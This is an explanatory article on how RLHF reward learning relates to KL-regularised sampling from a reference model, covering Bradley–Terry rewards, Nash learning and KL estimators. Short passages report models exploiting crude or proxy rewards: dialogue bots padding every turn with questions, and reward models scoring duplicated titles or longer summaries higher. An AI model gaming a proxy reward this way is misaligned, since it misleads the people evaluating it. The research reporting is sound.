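# How RLHF preference learning relates to KL-regularised sampling from a reference model

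## Language models, the reference model and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers ask people to choose between two or more responses to the same prompt, fit a scoring function (the reward) to those choices, and train the model to produce responses that score well. They usually also subtract a KL penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier model, the reference model.

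With the KL penalty, the training objective has an exact solution, which is the reference model's distribution with each response weighted up or down according to its reward. An aligned model is then a reweighted reference model, and developers can try to reach it by sampling from the reference as well as by training. They also have to choose which model to use as the reference. The obvious candidates are the raw pre-trained model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, though a model of a different size is also possible.

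### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in several of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model outputs a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

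To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π stands for the model and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the response. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.1. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and their probabilities are too small to handle comfortably: 200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Practitioners work with logarithms instead, because the log of a product is a sum. The three-token response has a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.69 = −2.30. (All logs here are natural ones, and the unit is the nat.)

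Most of the theory does not require the details of how a language model generates text token by token. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model as a single probability distribution over complete sequences.

The temperature is a number T that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities above become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution from the same network, and so a different reference model.

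### Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. It can then continue almost any document, but that is a different skill from answering a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives this mismatch as the reason for further training.

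Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same next-token objective but changes the training text. Contractors write examples of good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

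RLHF then trains the model on human judgements of outputs instead of examples to imitate. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked several outputs for each prompt, OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the supervised model to raise its reward. Labelers preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

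In this classic arrangement, the reference is the supervised model, frozen when RLHF begins. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning. Emulated fine-tuning, a method from *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), uses the pre-trained model as the reference instead, so the change to be explained includes everything after pre-training.

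### KL divergence and its two directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a tuned model π and a reference π_ref, at a single prompt:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model is the average log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a response to the reference model's, taken over responses sampled from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. Lambert notes that it is not formally a distance, though people call it one. Swapping the two models generally changes its value.

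A prompt with only two possible answers, yes and no, is enough to see the difference. The probabilities below are in that order.

| Reference | Tuned model | KL(π‖π_ref), "reverse" | KL(π_ref‖π), "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the tuned model gives an answer half the time that the reference almost never gives. The reverse KL is ½·log(0.5/0.99) + ½·log(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96, or about 1.61, and the rare answer contributes the 1.96. In the second row, the tuned model almost never gives an answer that the reference gives half the time, and the forward KL is the larger of the two. The contrast is greater when the rare answer's probability falls to zero. The reverse KL is infinite if the reference never answers "no" and the tuned model does so half the time, but it is only log 2, or about 0.69,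 if the reference answers "no" half the time and the tuned model never does.

RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence. The tuned model therefore incurs only a modest penalty for dropping much of what the reference does, but a large one for producing anything to which the reference assigns very low probability. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, analyse what happens when people want a response that the reference has almost stopped producing. As the response's reference probability goes to zero while its probability under the tuned model stays fixed, the penalty on it grows without limit and exceeds any finite reward.

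Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, measured from the training examples to the model. This divergence is large wherever the examples have probability and the model has little, so the model has to spread its probability over all the examples, including poor ones. The complaint about poor demonstrations comes from this.

There are far too many possible responses to compute the reverse KL by summing over them all, but it is an average over the tuned model's output, so it can be estimated by sampling. One generates a response with the tuned model, computes its log-probability under both models, and subtracts the reference model's value from the tuned model's. The difference is negative when the response is more likely under the reference model, but its average over the tuned model's distribution is always at least zero.

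In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write cheerful continuations of fiction passages and adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 10 nats. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so this is about 0.4 nats per token. At 10 nats, a continuation sampled from the tuned model is, in geometric mean, about 22,000 times more probable under that model than under the reference.

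### A running example

Suppose one prompt has exactly three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reference log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2 |

The response with the highest reward is the one the reference gives least often. Sampling from the reference earns an average reward of 0.5.

Training on the reward alone would move all the probability to C, for an average reward of 2. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they argue that it would be a fault even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce a range of outputs. The collapsed model has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. A model that gives each response a probability of one third has a divergence of only 0.24 nats and earns an average reward of 1.

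The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL, so the penalty strength β determines how much that movement lowers the score. At β = 1, the unchanged reference scores 0.5, the even split 0.76 and the collapsed model −0.30. At β = 0.1, the collapsed model scores 1.77, well above the other two. None of these three distributions is the best possible for either value of β.

### Where the penalty came from

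The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalised for departing from some prior behaviour. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. For melodies, they trained a network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and then used reinforcement learning to teach a second copy some rules of music theory while penalising divergence from the frozen one. In the original network's output, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run, while almost none did in the output of the tuned versions. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen network assigned its notes no higher probability than random choices.

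*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) next applied the KL penalty to dialogue. The rewards came mostly from signs that a user was enjoying the chat, such as positive sentiment, with a further reward for asking questions. Chatbots trained without the penalty scored well by asking a question on every turn and filling each utterance to the maximum of 30 tokens, with sentences like "where did you say to me?" The penalised bots stayed readable and became more polite and cheerful. Human raters gave the standard method an average total of 11.9 over five seven-point scales, and the same method with the penalty 14.0. The penalised bots also drew more positive reactions from users than the model they started from, but their quality ratings were no better. In this experiment the penalty prevented damage,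 but the rewards were too crude to add much.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to a large pre-trained language model and a reward learned from human comparisons. Their modified reward is the one still in use:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Averaged over the tuned model's responses, the second term is β times the reverse KL. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for including it. The term keeps the output varied, and it keeps the model within the range of text where the learned reward is reliable. The third reason is that the reference supplied part of the task definition in the style tasks, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid and the team relied on the reference to keep it coherent and on topic. To make the reference, the team lowered GPT-2's temperature and, for the style tasks, fine-tuned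 it on a collection of books before training on preferences.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues kept the formula and used the supervised summarisation model as the reference. Labelers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. InstructGPT took the same approach in 2022. During RLHF, its performance fell below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks, which suggests that penalising divergence from the supervised model had not preserved everything the pre-trained model could do. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on pre-training text. The KL penalty has still remained in use longer than most alternatives, and Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

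The choice of reference has mostly been a matter of convenience. Cha and Cho complain that researchers have studied how to keep a model close to its reference but have largely taken the reference as given. Ziegler and colleagues found an early hint that the choice matters when they ran RLHF for summarisation from both a pre-trained model and a supervised one. On Reddit posts, RLHF from the pre-trained model produced a model that copied whole sentences 71% of the time, compared with 6% for RLHF from the supervised model. On news articles, the rates were 98% and 30%. Labelers preferred the models that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. The copied summaries were more often accurate, though the team suspected that some labelers were using copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The comparison changed both the reference and the starting point of training, so it doesn't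 show which change caused the difference.

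## Learning a reward from human comparisons

The running example assumed rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Developers have to estimate rewards from people's choices between responses, and the estimates depend on who made the choices and which model wrote the responses.

### Collecting the comparisons

Each data point is a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. They published 64,832 of these comparisons. The people who wrote the posts had written some of the summaries, and the rest came from the team's models, mostly supervised ones. Going by the team's list of sources, only about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

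Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking each labeler to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Most of these responses came from supervised models. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

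People therefore mostly judge responses from the reference model or a closely related model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes an even closer connection, in which some developers first train the supervised model on the preferred responses from the same comparison data and then use that model as the reference.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into rewards, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

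P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ for the prompt x. The odds of choosing y₁ are e raised to the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. In the running example, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, so B is preferred to A with probability 0.731. C's reward is 2 higher than A's, so C is preferred to A with probability 0.881. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way.

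The reward model is usually a copy of the supervised language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the logistic loss, averaged over the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. Suppose the reward model already assigns the rewards from the running example. If a person chooses C over A, the loss is 0.13, and if they choose A over C, it is 2.13. Each choice pushes the chosen response's reward up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that choice. The strength is 0.119 when the person chooses C and 0.881 when they choose A. If people choose C 88.1% of the time, the pushes cancel and the rewards stay where they are. If everyone chooses C, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it.

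Most pairs get only one label, so the network has to estimate a frequency such as 88.1% from labels on similar responses to other prompts.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimising the loss still selects the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest, in KL divergence, to the real choice frequencies.

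### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose a developer adds 5 to every reward for one prompt, so that A, B and C now score 5, 6 and 7. The differences between the rewards stay the same and so do the predicted choices, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two sets of rewards. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so if a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 2, the comparisons give no reason to think the first is better.

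The undetermined constant does no harm in RLHF. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, called the target distribution, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The odds of C against A under the target distribution are therefore (0.1/0.6) · exp((r_C − r_A)/β), where the rewards also appear only as a difference. At β = 1, the odds are 1.23 whether A and C have rewards of 0 and 2 or 5 and 7. Stiennon and colleagues set the constant by convention so that the human-written summaries score zero on average, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT with their labelers' demonstrations.

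Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 raises the predicted chance that B beats A from 73.1% to 88.1%, so comparison data can rule out the doubled version. Doubling also changes the target distribution, exactly as halving β would. Only an added constant cancels, so *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) is too loose in describing Bradley–Terry rewards as scale-free.

The scale of the learned reward measures how consistently people choose. Suppose labelers choose at random in a fifth of the comparisons between A and C. C's share of the choices falls from 88.1% to 80.5%, and the reward gap that fits these choices falls from 2 to 1.42. The responses are no worse than before, but at the same β the tuned model would stay closer to the reference. To restore the original odds between A and C, the developer would have to reduce β to about 0.71 of its old value. A β that works well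 in one project is therefore a poor guide for another with different labelers.

### Where the fitted reward is reliable

If people compare A with B but never look at C, the data don't constrain C's reward. A reward model will still score C, because it scores any text, but that score comes from patterns the network found in other comparisons. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) follows common usage and calls the learned reward a proxy, to distinguish it from the true reward that people's preferences would define.

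Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries designed to be bad. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from r/tifu, a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 26% of the time. But the larger model scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once in 42% of cases. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time.

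The reward models handled unfamiliar prompts better than unusual responses, which caused the worst failures in these tests. On news articles, which were absent from the comparison data, the larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, and the labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

The KL penalty helps keep the tuned model away from such responses, but only if the reference model resembles the models that wrote the compared responses. If a developer fits a reward to comparisons of one model's output and uses a very different model as the reference, the penalty will hold the tuned model close to text that labelers may never have judged.

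The reward also depends on the model behind the data in a second way, which more labels do not remove. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a response's fitted reward summarises how it fares against the other responses in the data, and so depends on what they are. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right and every pair appeared, unlimited data would give the same rewards however often each response appeared. But suppose people prefer B to A and C to B 73.1% of the time, as before, and are evenly split between C and A. No Bradley–Terry model fits all three frequencies. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, which mostly produces A, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.58 for C. If A, B and C turn up equally often, the rewards are 0, 0.32 and 0.63. The highest-reward response changes from B to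 C, although people's preferences are the same in both cases.

### Disagreement between labelers

Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68% for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and 72% for InstructGPT, where chance agreement would be 50%. The rates vary with the material. In the summarisation project, labelers agreed 72% of the time across the whole training set, but only about 60% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. Two good summaries from the same model are hard to tell apart, so labels become less informative as the model improves.

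Some of the disagreement is error. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, and about 95% of the time when they discussed the cases first, though some of that increase may be due to politeness. Taking the majority view of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy for the groups in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar preferences, but it provides little evidence about the wider public because the labelers were about 40 contractors who had all passed the same screening test.

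Pairwise choices also make it hard to distinguish error from real differences in taste. In the running example, people would pick B 73.1% of the time if everyone preferred B to A but chose noisily, or if 73.1% of people always preferred B and the rest always preferred A. In either case, two people drawn at random would agree 61% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi report the more general result that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed group, and that doing so takes rankings of at least three. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but the loss split them into pairs and fitted one reward to everybody.

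*PAL* (2024) addresses this problem with the ideal point model, an older idea from psychology. In this model, each person has a preferred point in a space of possible responses and tends to choose whichever response is closer to it. Each person therefore has a different reward, and a developer has to decide whose to use or how to combine them.

### Preference models without a reward

A single reward also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If B has a higher reward than A and C has a higher reward than B, then C must have a higher reward than A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as a decisive disadvantage, since real preferences can be cyclic. Direct preference optimisation trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still assumes Bradley–Terry and so has the same limitation.

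Munos and colleagues show that a group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's do. In their example, three types of people judge three responses, and each type has one firm preference and is indifferent between the other pairs. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. With equal numbers of each type, the preferred response in each pair wins two-thirds of comparisons. If the first type is slightly rarer, response 1 gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry reward than the others. A model trained only to maximise reward would then produce only response 1, even though response 2 beats it in nearly two-thirds of comparisons.

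That conclusion applies to maximising reward without a KL penalty. With an ordinary penalty, the tuned model would stay close to the reference, because the three rewards in the example are almost equal. This does less damage, but the model learns almost nothing from the reward about preferences that are quite strong.

Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model instead, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a language model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other model. Because preferences can be cyclic, this language model may have to spread its probability over several responses. In the example with three types, it gives each response a probability of about one third. It is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a two-player game, meaning that when both players use it,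 neither gains by switching alone.

A model can have a higher average reward than another and still lose most comparisons with it, even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right, as Munos and colleagues also note. For example, suppose one model produces a response with a reward of 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always produces a response with a reward of 1. The first has twice the average reward, but the second wins 58% of comparisons.

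They also argue that a preference model hardly depends on which model wrote the training responses, because it takes both responses in each comparison as input. This removes the problem of B and C changing places above, but not the problem of unfamiliar text. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) warns that a preference model fine-tuned on the initial model's responses often performs poorly outside that distribution.

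Dropping the reward does not mean dropping the reference. Munos and colleagues study a version of the game in which both players pay a KL penalty:

maximise over π, minimise over π′: P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref)

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same objective. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalties also guarantee only one equilibrium, because they make the objective strictly concave for the first player and strictly convex for the second.

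If the opponent's strategy is fixed at the equilibrium π*, its penalty is just a constant. What remains for the first player is the ordinary RLHF objective, with the probability of beating π* as the reward. The equilibrium is therefore another reweighted reference model:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to one. Since π* appears on both sides, the formula doesn't give π* directly, and an algorithm has to approach it in steps. Nash-MD, one of Munos and colleagues' algorithms, does this by playing the current model against a geometric mixture of itself and the initial model.

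*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the solution has this exponential form under both kinds of preference model. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium can raise or lower a response's reference probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a response that the reference gives once in a billion samples can't become more common than about one in 45,000. For the same reason, a given β has different effects in the two methods. At β = 0.1 in the running example, the Nash equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.70, whereas the target distribution for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gives C a probability above 0.999.

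The limit on how far the solution can move from the reference model also helps with collecting data. Wu and colleagues analyse a procedure in which each new comparison pairs a response from the current model with one from the reference. They prove that the total shortfall from the best possible performance grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, their bound for general preferences contains the factor e^(1/β), so it becomes very weak when β is small.

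## The KL penalty and the distribution it aims at

With a reward in place, developers train the model to make the following quantity as large as possible for each prompt:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

E is the average over responses sampled from π. The examples so far used the exact solution of this objective without deriving it. The derivation is short, and it also gives exactly how far an imperfectly trained model falls short of the objective's optimal value.

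### Deriving the solution

The prompt stays the same throughout, so the notation below omits it. Both terms of the objective are averages over the tuned model's responses, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The next step takes out a factor of −β and rewrites r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), which brings everything under a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

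The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't generally add up to one. Its sum over all responses is the normaliser Z, and dividing by Z gives the target distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The denominator inside the logarithm is therefore Z · π*(y). Since the probabilities π(y) add up to one, Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

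J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on the tuned model. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only solution and its score is β · log Z. Any other model scores lower by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this equality to treat maximising the objective and sampling approximately from π* as the same problem.

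The KL penalty in the objective measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference. The shortfall is a separate KL divergence, which measures how far the model still is from the target.

In the running example at β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 for B and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739 for C. Their sum, Z, is 2.154.

| | Reference | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
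|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.6 | 0.279 | 0.072 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.3 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| C (reward 2) | 0.1 | 0.343 | 0.660 |
| Z | | 2.154 | 8.277 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 1.064 | 1.587 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.297 | 1.061 |

The best possible score at β = 1 is log 2.154, or 0.768. The even split between the three responses scored 0.76 earlier, which is within 0.01 of the optimum. The unchanged reference falls short by 0.268, and the model that always answers C falls short by 1.070. Each model's gap equals its KL divergence from the target.

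When β is very large, the target distribution is almost the same as the reference model's. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward response among those the reference model can produce.

### Reference odds and preference odds

Dividing the target probabilities of two responses cancels Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The formula therefore connects the comparison data directly to the tuned model's behaviour:

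target odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the target odds for C against A are 1.23, because people prefer C by 7.39 to one but A is six times as likely as C under the reference. At β = 0.5, squaring the preference odds gives 54.6, and the target odds rise to 9.1.

The same formula gives the value of β below which a rare but better response becomes more likely than a common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this value is the difference in the two responses' rewards divided by the difference in their reference log-probabilities. C becomes more likely than A once β falls below 1.12 and more likely than B once β falls below 0.91, so the most likely response is B at β = 1 and C at β = 0.5.

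If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so they keep their reference odds at every value of β. Lowering β takes probability away from lower-reward responses, but it doesn't spread probability more evenly among responses with equal rewards.

A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the target, because the target multiplies the reference probability by a factor that is finite for any finite reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a response with a very low reference probability can still be out of reach in practice. Suppose the reference gives an excellent response a probability of one in a billion and an ordinary response a probability of 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.84 makes them equally likely under the target, and this advantage corresponds to a preference of only about six to one. Yet a training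 run that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never sample the excellent response.

### Training towards the target

Developers can't compute the target distribution by listing every response, so RLHF approaches it by sampling responses from the current model. Each response gets a penalised reward, r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Training then makes responses with above-average penalised rewards more likely and the others less likely.

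This process makes no further corrections at the target distribution, because no response there does better than average. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232. Subtracting them from the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 leaves 0.768 in each case.

The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so the program can compute the penalty one token at a time. Averaging the log-ratio over samples gives an estimate of the KL divergence that is correct in the long run but noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate can even be negative, although a KL divergence can't be. For instance, if the program samples only A, the estimate is −0.768 when the true value is 0.297.

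To reduce the noise, Amini and colleagues replace the sampled token's log-ratio at each position with the exact average log-ratio over the whole vocabulary. The models already compute the probabilities this requires, so the change adds no computation, and the variance is never higher. The estimator made training more stable when the team trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. The resulting models were also more often among those with the best reward for their KL divergence.

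A more widely used alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds a term that averages to zero:

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

The plain log-ratio is called K1. In the example, K3 is 0.387 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.524 for C. It is never negative and has the same average as K1, 0.297. K3 does not always have lower variance than K1, although *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says it does. Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. K3 contains the ratio π_ref/π, which becomes enormous if the program samples a response that has a very low probability under the tuned model but a high one under the reference.

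An estimator of the KL penalty can also have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. RLHF with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so it affects training through the scores of sampled responses. Other implementations add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly. With K1, the second approach adds only noise to the gradient, because probabilities sum to one and the average gradient of log π over the model's own samples is therefore zero.

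Shah and colleagues tested these variants by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct on average; stable | Biased; unstable |
| K3 | Biased; training collapsed | Biased; stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at three of the four values of β the researchers tried. Only K1 in the reward had the correct average gradient, and the researchers report that unbiased variants produced better models, including on science questions outside the training material.

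GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method for training models to reason, adds K3 to the loss. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some of its users may have been penalising the forward KL divergence unintentionally. Training this way can be stable, but it no longer aims at π*, so the behaviour of GRPO-trained models is imperfect evidence about the target distribution.

### The Bayesian reading

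The formula for the target distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in light of evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the target distribution as an actual Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward.

To make this precise, they introduce a yes-or-no event called optimality, which has probability exp(r(y)) given the response y. A probability can't exceed one, so the reward must never be above zero. The rewards can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from all of them leaves the target unchanged. In the running example at β = 1, subtracting 2 gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0, and the event has probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.081, 0.110 and 0.100. Dividing by their sum, 0.292, gives 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, as before.

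The odds formula is Bayes' rule in odds form, with the preference odds in place of the likelihood ratio. At β = 0.5 the preference odds are squared, as if a second, independent observation had provided equally strong evidence.

RLHF training then corresponds to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute. Variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions, here those a neural network can represent, for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The shortfall formula describes the same search.

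Korbak and colleagues value this reading mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. A model can turn out badly because the developer specified the wrong target or because training approximated the right one poorly, and these problems have different remedies. This reading also allows targets that don't come from an exponentiated reward. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target can give zero probability to every response containing a swear word and keep the others in the same proportions as in the reference model.

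They add that better exploration wouldn't prevent the collapse described earlier, because maximising reward alone penalises putting any probability on a response that isn't the best. They also argue that a spread of responses is useful in practice, because it shows how uncertain a model is and because methods that combine many samples often give better answers than the single most probable output.

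This argument is stronger for open-ended requests than for questions with one right answer. Varying the final answer to an arithmetic problem has no benefit, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a case for caring only about the best output in translation or summarisation. A developer who wants variety could also reward it directly. But when the reward is imperfect, the prior is also useful because it limits how far mistaken evidence can move the model.

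Korbak and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They observe that reward maximisation without a KL penalty degrades the model, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) adds that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. Maximising the KL-penalised reward and matching π* are mathematically equivalent, because J(π) and −β · KL(π‖π*) differ only by a constant.

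Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their 2022 paper. They take the learned reward as given, offer little help with choosing β, and note that a network may be unable to represent the target distribution. They also couldn't explain why the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues had found at Anthropic.

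### How much reward a given divergence buys

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact formula for the increase in average reward from the reference to the target distribution:

reward gain = β · [KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)]

The proof starts by taking logarithms in the definition of π*, which gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The average reward is therefore β · KL(π*‖π_ref) + β · log Z over responses from π*, and −β · KL(π_ref‖π*) + β · log Z over responses from π_ref. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the formula above.

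In the running example at β = 1, the gain is 1.0645 − 0.5 = 0.5645, which is the sum of the two divergences, 0.2970 and 0.2675. At β = 0.5, the divergences are 1.061 and 1.113, and the gain is 1.087, half their sum.

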